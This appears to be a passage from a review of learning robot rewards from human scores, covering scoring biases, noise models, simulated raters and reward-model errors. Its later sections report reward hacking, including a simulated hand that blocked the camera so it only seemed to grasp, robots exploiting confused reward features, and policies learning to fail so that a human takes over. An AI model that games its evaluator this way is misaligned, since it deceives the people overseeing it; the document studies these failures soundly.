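Some scores mislead the robot because players intend them differently from how the software uses them. In the cake game, players could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players sent positive ones about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Because no correct action could have earned that praise, Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the players were telling Sophie what to pick up next. The learning algorithm instead used these messages as rewards for whatever Sophie had just done.

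Someone scoring the cup task live might similarly send a +1 when the gripper stops beside the handle, meaning "now close it". The robot would learn that stopping there is good. A player scoring a replay has no next action to suggest, so this mistake should be rare in self-scores. But players who know their scores will train a robot may still use them to give advice. They might give a failed attempt an 8 because it took the right route past the jar. Scoring each stretch separately would let them praise the route and mark down the failure.

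A more serious mismatch arises when people use a score to say "that was correct" but the robot treats it as a reward to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. Each person saw one move by each of 24 dogs and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The responses averaged −0.03, so these people were not generous overall. Yet 36 of them rewarded at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog would want to repeat.

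Sixteen people tended to reward any step onto the path, whichever way the dog was going, so the dog could earn treats by walking back and forth. Another 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which also creates a loop. The dog can take three correct steps along the path, two wrong ones through the garden and a correct one back to the start. At +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, each lap earns 2. Across all 39 people, this lap earned 1.20 on average. Subtracting a small constant from every score would not have removed the loop.

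In another experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule and then performed perfectly for seven days. People gradually reduced the rewards for the steps along the way, but those rewards stayed positive. Ho and colleagues then had 180 people teach dogs that actually learned. Dogs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but people couldn't reliably teach them to go into the house. The researchers found no sign that people cut the rewards these dogs were exploiting.

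People did much better with dogs that treated each score as evidence about what the teacher wanted. These dogs started with a list of possible target behaviours, each called π*, and updated the probability of each one with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | scores) ∝ P(scores | π*) × P(π*)

If a teacher rewards a dog for a step up the path, the dog becomes more likely to choose behaviours that include that step. More treats for the same step make the dog surer that the step is right, but they don't give it a reason to go back and repeat it. People taught dogs that learned this way the whole task.

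The list contained 2,592 behaviours for a garden of nine tiles. A robot arm working from camera images has far too many possible behaviours to list, and engineers would also need a good model of how players choose their scores. But the finding probably applies to self-scoring too. A player who gives "moved to the cup" an 8 almost certainly means that the movement was right. Engineers who use the 8 as an ordinary reward therefore need to at least subtract as much for backing away from the cup as they add for approaching it.

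### When the standard moves

The same action can deserve praise when a beginner does it and criticism when an expert does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people score this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. In the first two attempts, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

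On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen bad behaviour gave the first step of that third attempt an average of +9.8. Those who had seen good behaviour gave it −10.8, and those who had already seen the "alright" route twice gave it −18.3. The step was identical in all three groups, so people were partly scoring whether the dog was improving.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in much the same way, called the advantage:

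A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V is the expected total reward if it acts as usual from s onward. A positive advantage, Q − V, means the action is better than the robot's usual behaviour.

Suppose a trainer thinks missing the shelf is worth 2, dropping the cup onto it from a few centimetres is worth 5, and setting the cup down gently is worth 8.

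| | Early, when the robot usually misses | Later, when it usually sets the cup down gently |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the short drop | 5 | 5 |
| Value of usual behaviour | 2 | 8 |
| Advantage of the short drop | +3 | −3 |
| Trainer's score | +1 | −1 |

A reward model treats both scores as measurements of how good a short drop is. With equal numbers of each, it learns a value of 0, and with 30 early scores and 10 later ones, it learns +0.5. Gentle placement may get a lower value, because trainers stop praising what they have come to expect. If it received +1 the first five times and 0 the next 35, its average would be about 0.13, and the robot would learn to prefer dropping the cup.

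If the software reads the scores as advantages, they don't conflict. The early +1 makes the drop more likely while the alternative is missing the shelf, and the later −1 makes it less likely once the robot can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues built this reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each score f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

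Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A positive score strengthens the action, a negative one weakens it, and a score of 0 changes nothing. COACH has no reward model.

It also works with some kinds of generous scoring. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the changes are still right on average if scores are too high by an amount that depends on the situation but not on the action. Pushing up the probability of every action equally has no effect, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. This no longer holds if a trainer is generous towards some actions and not others.

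On a wheeled TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and later a single reward for doing the same. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still, and the robot started moving. One of the researchers did all the training, so the tests are little evidence of how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

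Human scores also only roughly match advantages. People who had watched the dog take the "alright" route twice should have scored it about 0 the third time, since it was no better or worse than usual, but their scores averaged −18.3. They may have been punishing a lack of progress. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy when every score equals the advantage, a condition these scores don't meet.

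COACH also has to match each score to the right moment. On the TurtleBot, it applied scores to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier. A version for neural networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used a delay of just over a second. If the delay is wrong, a score for tipping the jar could be applied to whatever the robot did next. Players who mark stretches of a replay largely avoid this problem.

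A bigger obstacle to using COACH with self-scores is that COACH treats each score as a comparison with what the robot usually does, while players compare their actions with what they themselves usually manage, or with no fixed standard at all. Stored scores also go out of date as the robot learns. If engineers reused the early +1 for a short drop after the robot had learned to place cups gently, COACH would push the robot back towards dropping them.

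No experiment has followed players' scores of their own robot control for long enough to measure how their standards change. If they score themselves as people scored the dog, they will get stricter as they improve. A rough placement might earn a 7 in the first week, when the player drops half the cups, and a 4 in the sixth. If the player has also become faster, the model may learn to penalize speed, for the same reason that it can learn to reward speed from one player's generous scores.

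Standards can also loosen. Many of Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers became more generous on a second viewing, so engineers can't just add points to later scores on the assumption that players become stricter. They could instead measure the drift as they would measure differences in generosity between players, by having the player rescore a first-week recording in the sixth week. Comparing attempts only within the same week would remove the drift without any rescoring, but the model would then have no evidence that the player's sixth-week attempts were better than those from the first week.

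## What inconsistent scores do to the learned policy

Unlike random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, a drift in players' scoring standards over the weeks leaves a pattern that engineers can measure. How much scoring errors harm the learned policy depends more on whether they affect all the robot's possible actions equally than on how large they are.

### When errors average out

Suppose one placement of the cup deserves a 7 and another a 6, and scores for each vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 2. The typical distance between the average of n independent scores and the right value, called the standard error, is 2/√n. It is 2 for a single score and 0.5 for the average of 16.

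The table gives the chance that the worse placement gets the higher average score, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. In the last column, the camera hides a bump in the worse placement, so every player scores it 1.5 points too high.

| Scores per placement | Standard error | Wrong order, random error only | Wrong order, with the hidden bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8% | 76% |
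| 64 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 92% |

With the bump hidden, the average scores settle at 7 for the better placement and 7.5 for the worse one, so collecting more scores makes the wrong ranking more certain. If the camera raised both scores by 1.5, the ranking would stay correct, but the extra reward at every step could still teach a robot to hover.

Sixteen scores from one player are usually less informative than one score from each of 16 players. If a quarter of the variance comes from an error the player repeats every time they score a placement, the standard error after 16 scores is about 1.1, and it never falls below 1 however many scores that player adds. A reward model rarely gets 16 scores for the same recording, so it averages over recordings that look similar, which works only if they are also similar in quality.

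Choices between two clips can also contain random errors. If careful players would prefer clip A with probability p, and a fraction ε of the answers get flipped at random, the recorded preference q satisfies

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With p = 0.9 and 20% of answers flipped, 74% of the recorded answers still favour A. Flipping fewer than half of the answers weakens the preference without reversing it, and flipping exactly half removes it.

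Even randomly flipped answers can change what the robot does, because they shrink large differences in fitted reward more than small ones. Suppose players prefer an attempt that leaves the jar standing 99% of the time, and an attempt that is one second faster 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, keeping the jar standing is worth about 11 seconds. After 20% of the answers flip, the fitted rewards make it worth fewer than 6. A robot that could save eight seconds by knocking over the jar would now do so, even though the rewards still rank every pair of clips that players compared in the right order. Engineers can correct for this by including the flip rate in the loss function, as Christiano and colleagues did, but the correction depends on an accurate estimate of that rate.

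Errors are more dangerous when they depend on what is in the clip. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) formally distinguishes this non-uniform label noise from uniform noise. For example, a quick placement might scratch the shelf while a slower one does not. Everyone who sees the scratch prefers the slow placement, but 60% of players miss it and prefer the quick one. If 100 players choose, there is about a 97% chance that the recorded majority favors the quick placement, the reverse of what players would want if they had all seen the scratch.

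Numerical scores might still rank the two placements correctly when many players miss the scratch. If players give the slow placement a 7, and give the quick one an 8 when they miss the scratch and a 3 when they see it, the quick one averages 6 when 60% of players miss the scratch. The slow placement keeps the higher average as long as fewer than 80% miss it, because players who see the scratch score the quick placement so low. A method that fits average ratings, such as R4, should keep this advantage, but a method that counts which placement each player preferred loses it.

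### A model of unreliable choice

To learn from choices that are sometimes wrong, engineers need an assumption about how people make mistakes. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the value of option i to the person and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they become more certain to pick the best option. When one of two options is better by 1, a person with β = 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 10 almost never misses it. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options and β = 1.

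Choices alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards, because the formula contains only their product. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) got around this by giving people a known goal and estimating β from how closely their behaviour matched it. They estimated it separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, choices between two attempts, and pressing a stop button. They then used these estimates to work out an unknown goal.

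Most of the tests used simulated people and small grid worlds where the colour of each square determined the reward. The program collected five pieces of feedback for each of four known goals, then five more to infer an unknown goal. When the feedback was unreliable, fitting β produced much better behaviour than leaving it at the default of 1, and worked about as well as using the true value.

Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a player mistakenly chooses the worse of two clips whose values differ by 2. If the software assumes a reliability of β = 0.1, the probability of this choice under the player's true preferences is 45%. With β = 1 it is 12%, and with β = 5 it is about 1 in 22,000. At β = 5, a single mistake is therefore enough to make the software infer the wrong preferences. Setting β too low only makes it slower to infer the right ones.

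Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that the Boltzmann model does not describe. Fitting β helped with people who undervalued later rewards or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not with people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of a good outcome. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than using an exact model of the bias. With very short-sighted people, nearly every goal explained the behaviour equally well, so no choice of β could identify the right one.

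The team also ran a small study with seven real people. Each gave five demonstrations and five choices for each of five goals, using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the software learned from demonstrations, but made little difference for choices, because people made those almost perfectly. It helped especially when the software could choose which kind of feedback to request. Clumsy controls likewise spoil robot-game players' actions more than their judgement, so engineers should probably use a lower β for what players do than for how they compare it afterwards. But the participants compared attempts with a goal that the researchers had given them, and had no stake in the answer, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well players would judge their own attempts.

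### Simulated people who make mistakes

The flip formula assumes plenty of answers, whereas robots learn from limited data. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how well two algorithms coped, using a program that compared clips according to the simulator's true reward. They gave the program one weakness at a time:

| Simulated person | How they answer |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
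| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Undecided | Calls similar clips equal |
| Short-sighted | Gives each earlier step 10% less weight than the next |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted person gives the first step about 0.6% as much weight as the last, so a jar falling at the start would hardly affect their answer.

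The tasks were making a two-legged and a four-legged figure walk, and making a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into a hole. Each combination of person, task and algorithm had ten runs. Both algorithms learned fairly well from people whose answers were correct, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic people. A 10% flip rate is far below the 50% that would erase a preference, but it likely hurt learning because the program labelled each pair only once, so there were no repeat labels to offset a wrong answer, and a neural network can memorize individual wrong answers.

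Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains the network to give each answer a probability of 95% instead of 100%, helped only marginally. On the harder walking task, people who could skip a comparison or call two clips equal were more useful than people who had to choose every time, even though the forced choices were always correct. This suggests a game should include buttons for "about the same" and "can't compare".

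Researchers still use these simulated people. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for tolerating wrong preferences, defines its mistaken and undecided people in the same way. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the weaknesses to good-or-bad marks on single clips and combines them, flipping up to 20% of marks and skipping a quarter. None of these simulated people favors a particular player, and a flip is equally likely whether the clip shows a fallen jar or a perfect landing. The tests are therefore more informative about careless scoring than about the biases that self-scoring is likely to produce.

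### Wrong assumptions about the player

If players have biases, an engineer could try to learn them from data instead of assuming a formula. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on recorded actions, without scores. It starts from a proof that biases can't be learned this way without further assumptions. A player who tips over the jar may want it upright and be clumsy, or may want it tipped over and be skilful. Both explanations fit the recording, and collecting more recordings wouldn't distinguish between them.

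Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. In one version, they gave the software the goal for some tasks, and it learned the person's planning habits from those. In the other, it began with a model of a competent person and adjusted from there. The demonstrators were 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goal.

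| What the software assumed | Average over all 12 | Overconfident person | Overconfident person with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person acts perfectly | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Nothing, but some goals are known | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| The person is competent at first, then adjusts | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Learning the person's habits worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but the same software collected only 2.6% of the possible reward when it did not start by assuming the person was competent. Learning habits also required a neural network that imitates planning, and the network planned imprecisely. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version that learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit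 of learning the biases.

If a player gives the episode with the jar a 1, that score shows whether they wanted the jar to fall. But scores can be ambiguous too, since the fast player might simply have been a generous scorer.

A biased person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who were merging into traffic and differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preference. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes swung off the road to overtake, but only if they cared a lot about speed. Software that was given how far ahead each driver planned then inferred which of four preferences the driver had. It typically assigned the right one a probability of about 50% for three-step drivers, but only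 25%, no better than guessing, for seven-step drivers.

Something similar could happen in the cup game. Expert players who are both fast and gentle on every attempt don't show which they would sacrifice. Beginners have to choose between speed and gentleness, so their play shows which matters more to them.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues applied the Boltzmann model to people with other biases, their software's conclusions could be worse than if it had not used the people's behaviour at all. Modelling the right kind of bias, such as short-sightedness, often gave much better results than the Boltzmann model, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. All the people in these experiments were simulated.

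*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model of a person can produce a very wrong reward, which casts doubt on the value of improving the model. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal is far from the one inferred. The construction is contrived, because the person's behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the recordings.

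They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c describes how sharply the data single out one reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The result holds only if behaviour responds smoothly to what the person wants. Roughly, if raising the reward for the left side of the shelf has made someone less likely to go right, raising it further must not make them more likely to go right again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

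In these experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person improved. Most of the people were simulated, but one test used recordings of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Software that assumed expert play would treat the crash site as evidence of where they wanted to land. As the researchers blended more of the players' real habits into the model, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. This test involved inferring only one number, though, so it is weak evidence about reward models with thousands or millions of parameters.

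### Checking simulated people against real ones

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) has since compared simulated people directly with real ones. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took over when they thought it necessary, which gave about 200,000 recorded steps. They gave no scores, but taking over, like a low score, is a judgement that the robot is doing badly.

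Many simulated people step in when the robot's next action is poor. The real people stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, when the robot's action was hardly worse than at other times. If players score replays in the same way, a low score for one stretch may partly reflect the stretch before it.

Their corrections were also poor. After a typical corrective action, the task would take about 3.2 times as long to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person stepped in. Only 52% to 70% of the person's actions were better than the ones the robot would have taken.

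The choice of simulated person also changed which learning method looked best. In a comparison of six methods on two simulated tasks, a simulated person who steps in when progress stalls produced the same ranking by final success rate as four real people did. Two others, one who reacts to poor actions and one who steps in at random, produced different rankings. The match may be partly luck, with so few people and methods, and even the best simulated person predicted individual takeovers poorly. When it stepped in, a real person had done so only 17.5% of the time. Still, the disagreement between the simulated people is a good reason to doubt rankings of reward-learning methods that rely on simulated people alone.

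Real people's choices can also conflict with the programmed reward more often than random choices would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human choices between clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and 60% of the choices in one and 55% in the other contradicted the simulator's reward. The paper treats these contradictions as noise. In its tests with a four-legged robot, preference-learning methods performed worse when close to half the answers were flipped.

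But noise probably doesn't explain why people contradicted the reward 60% of the time. Random button presses would contradict it only half the time, so unless the dataset is very small, people were probably judging something that the reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, five volunteers compared clips of a robot with each clip's true reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with less reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

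If a game's programmed reward depended only on getting a cup to the shelf, a player's low score for a clumsy but successful movement would count as an error. But the player's dislike of clumsy movement may be what engineers hope to learn. Simulated people can't help with this problem, because they have no preferences beyond the programmed reward.

A single person's scores are often inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how people score language models' answers and found that the typical annotator often gave similar cases scores at least 15 points apart. If players are like these annotators, removing the few least consistent ones would leave most of the inconsistency.

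### Players who want different things

Some differences between players are not errors at all. Half the players might want the cup on the left of the shelf, where they can reach it, and half on the right, away from the edge of the counter. A reward model that doesn't know who gave which score learns the average:

| Where the cup goes | Players who prefer left | Players who prefer right | Average |
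|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The robot puts the cup in the middle, which is nobody's first choice. That may be a reasonable compromise for a shared kitchen, but a poor one if each player will have their own robot. Collecting more scores won't change this, because the average is already accurate.

Averaging scores is still safer than averaging actions. If half the players steer left around a jar and half steer right, a robot that learns the average movement drives straight into it. A reward model learns to score both detours high and a collision low, as long as some recordings show a collision.

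Players' combined choices between clips can also form a cycle. Suppose there are three equal groups of players. From best to worst, the first ranks attempts as fast, gentle, quiet; the second as gentle, quiet, fast; and the third as quiet, fast, gentle. Two-thirds of players then prefer fast to gentle, two-thirds prefer gentle to quiet, and two-thirds prefer quiet to fast. No single set of rewards can represent this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three kinds of attempt the same reward, so what the robot does depends on accidents of training.

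*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative clips for a person to compare. The paper notes that crowdsourced data for training robots may combine several preferences, which methods designed for a single person may struggle to capture. It leaves adapting the method to several people for future work.

One remedy is to learn several rewards. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* groups users with similar preferences and learns a representative reward for each group, though its tests of grouping used simulated users. *PrefMoE* (2026) is designed to handle crowd workers who contradict each other about the same pair of robot clips and sometimes later contradict themselves. Its reward model combines several smaller networks, called experts, with a router that sets how much each expert contributes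 for each clip. In simulated walking and arm tasks, it outperformed earlier reward models.

Splitting players into groups also leaves fewer scores per group. If sixteen scores are divided equally among four groups, each group has four, and the standard error doubles from 0.5 to 1. Grouping can also make a shared mistake look like a preference. The 60% of players who missed the scratch would look like a group that prefers fast placements and doesn't mind scratches. To check, the game could show them a close-up of the shelf and ask again. Players who change their answer had missed the scratch, and the rest probably don't mind it.

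### Using people's judgement to guide exploration

Engineers can leave unreliable judgements uncorrected if they use them where errors do less harm. HuGE (Human Guided Exploration) uses them to decide where a robot should practise. People see two images of situations the robot has reached and pick the one closer to the goal. Their answers train a network, called a goal selector, to estimate how close any situation is to the goal.

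*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which introduced HuGE, describes the rest of the procedure. The robot heads for a situation that the selector rates highly, then moves at random to discover what lies beyond it. The software then relabels the recording as a successful attempt to reach whatever the robot reached, and trains the policy on it.

If people wrongly say that the corner of the shelf is close to the goal, the robot wastes time exploring the corner. But it still learns correctly how to reach the corner, because its recordings show how to get there. Using the same answers as a reward would reward the robot for staying there. With the selector, the robot is sent elsewhere when better answers arrive, and it can keep practising even if no answers arrive for hours.

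According to the MIT News article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, 109 non-experts in 13 countries supplied the answers for the tests on real robot arms. They took less than two minutes to label 30 images or videos. The arms learned to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. HuGE learned faster than the methods the team compared it with, and it performed better with the crowd's answers than with data the researchers had produced and labelled themselves. The developers expect the robot to learn the task eventually even when some answers are wrong, but if most people made the same mistake, it could spend a very long time in the wrong places.

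HuGE also needs a goal that an image can show, and an image can't show whether a landing was soft. In the cup game, HuGE could help the robot find its way to the shelf, but training it to be gentle would still require a reward model.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections in a similar way. Their method, also called Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to every step when a person is in control, which encourages the robot to try similar actions. The robot's main reward is still given automatically for finishing the task. As the robot improves, people take over less often and the bonus fades.

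Reinforcement learning passes reward back to earlier steps, and the steps just before a takeover are usually the ones where the robot was failing. An ordinary algorithm would therefore learn to fail so that a person takes over. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. It chooses the robot's actions using the estimate that includes the bonus, but values later steps using only the one that leaves it out. When the team merged the two, success fell as the bonus grew.

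On two-armed robots, Q-OIL put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the same approach without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% without the bonus. The pouring results come from only ten attempts per method, and the backpack results from 30.

Another option is to combine two unreliable signals that are wrong in different situations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained software on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, using a rough hand-written reward together with corrections from simulated and real people. Using both worked better than using either alone, because the corrections fixed some of the reward's mistakes and the reward reduced the effect of bad corrections. In the cup game, a simple rule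 that rewards getting the cup onto the shelf could limit the harm from a careless score. It would not help with the scratch, which the rule doesn't measure and most players don't see.

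## How the robot exploits errors in the learned reward

The robot tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that the reward model rates highest, so it is more likely to settle on a behaviour that the model overrates than on one that it underrates. For example, if most players miss the scratches that an action leaves, the model may overrate that action, and training may then make the robot do it more often.

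### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose a robot can pick up the cup with any of ten equally good grasps, and the reward model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across many grasps, but the robot picks the grasp with the highest estimate. Because the grasps are equally good, this is the one with the largest error in its favour, and the model overrates it by about 1.5 on average.

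| Equally good grasps to choose from | Average overrating of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The overrating does no harm here, because any grasp would work equally well. If the true quality of the grasps also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of ten is on average 1.1 better than a typical grasp and overrated by 1.1. Choosing by an unreliable reward still helps, but only half of the apparent gain is real. With errors three times as large, the chosen grasp is on average only 0.5 better than a typical one and overrated by 4.4.

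A trained reward model gives the same output whenever it receives the same images, so more practice doesn't average out its errors. If it overrates a grasp, the robot can get too much reward every time it repeats that grasp.

### Situations that players never steer into

The reward model's errors are also larger for behaviour that players don't record. Players try to get the cup onto the shelf, so their recordings cover the usual routes and accidents. Nobody spends an episode pressing the cup against the camera or shaking it above the jar, so the model has no scores for such behaviour to learn from, and its output there is a guess.

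Suppose the robot can choose among 100 familiar movements, each with a true reward of 7, and 100 unfamiliar ones, each with a true reward of 3. The model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar movements and 2.5 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will typically be about 8.3 among the familiar movements and 9.3 among the unfamiliar ones, so the robot will usually choose an unfamiliar movement whose true reward is only 3. More recordings of the familiar movements would make their estimates more accurate but wouldn't change this.

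Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained while the reward model was still receiving new comparisons. The new agents' predicted reward kept rising as their game scores collapsed. The frozen models had worked well for the agents they were trained alongside, but the new agents probably reached situations that the old ones had never been in.

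A reward model fit once to players' self-scores is also frozen, and it has the further disadvantage that its training data includes no scores for actions the robot chose itself.

### A fooled scorer, a wrong feature or a wrong goal

Reward hacking can stem from problems with the person's scoring, the reward model or the instructions. Collecting more scores helps with only some of these problems.

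In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, people compared clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward model had accurately learned people's mistaken judgements, so more comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the mistake. The developers instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

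Players scoring their own attempts should rarely mistake a failed grasp for a successful one, because they soon find out that the hand is empty when they try to lift the object. They can't test the grasp this way when they score a robot's attempts on video.

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from correct judgements. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robots. For each task, a program supplied 52,326 comparisons of recordings, all correct according to the true reward. The resulting reward models ordered nearly all new pairs correctly, but robots trained with those models often failed.

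| Task | New pairs in the right order | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recording showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. For example, the spoon might start at position +10, which is 10 cm in front of the mouth at 0. In the recordings, a lower number nearly always meant the spoon was closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward a lower number instead of a shorter distance, so it gave −10, behind the person's head, a higher reward than the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and past it.

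The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and spinning was far faster than any recorded movement. The reward models gave these failed policies higher scores than policies that did the task properly, so the fault lay in the learned reward, not in the robot's training. The accuracy test did not detect the problem because its test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion.

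The reward model's inputs also affect how well the robot learns. Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. In another test of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4% when it didn't. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The robot could therefore feed someone without data on where the food was, but the reward model needed that data to learn what counted as feeding. This is a strong reason to record whatever players could see when they gave their scores, even if the robot will work without it.

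Tien and colleagues also found that errors in the comparisons made the robots behave worse without necessarily lowering the reward model's test accuracy. Robots trained with a reward model that was 99.5% accurate on held-out pairs behaved worse than robots trained with one that was 98.5% accurate.

If the instructions name the wrong goal, even perfect scores and a perfect reward model won't help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen but asks only for a clean attic. The robot then earns more reward by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both of the other rooms. Similarly, if the instructions in the cup game told players to score only whether the cup reached the shelf, they could score every attempt accurately and the robot would still have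 no reason to avoid the jar.

### When success and failure rise together

Recent robot experiments have mostly tested general-purpose reward models, which score how well a robot in a video is following an instruction. These models learn from large collections of recordings with mostly automatic labels, so the results are evidence about what happens after a reward model is built, not about players scoring their own actions.

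Checking the outcome makes some failures obvious. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model often gave reward before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Other errors in the reward only slow the robot's learning. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a real arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with the Robometer reward model, but only to 55% with the reward model from *RoboReward* (2026), which often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Learned rewards can also work very well. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a robot went from almost no successes to a 95% success rate after 150 attempts, or about an hour of practice.

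Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, a different team from the one that trained the memory-card robot used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle of three drawers (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The "wrong drawer" column counts attempts that failed to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one further.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
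| None (before training) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| The simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | 31% | 16% |

Success rose by 10 percentage points, and an engineer who tracked only that would have concluded that training was working. The team then ran the trained policies on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of 120 trials before training, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training with the simulator's measure.

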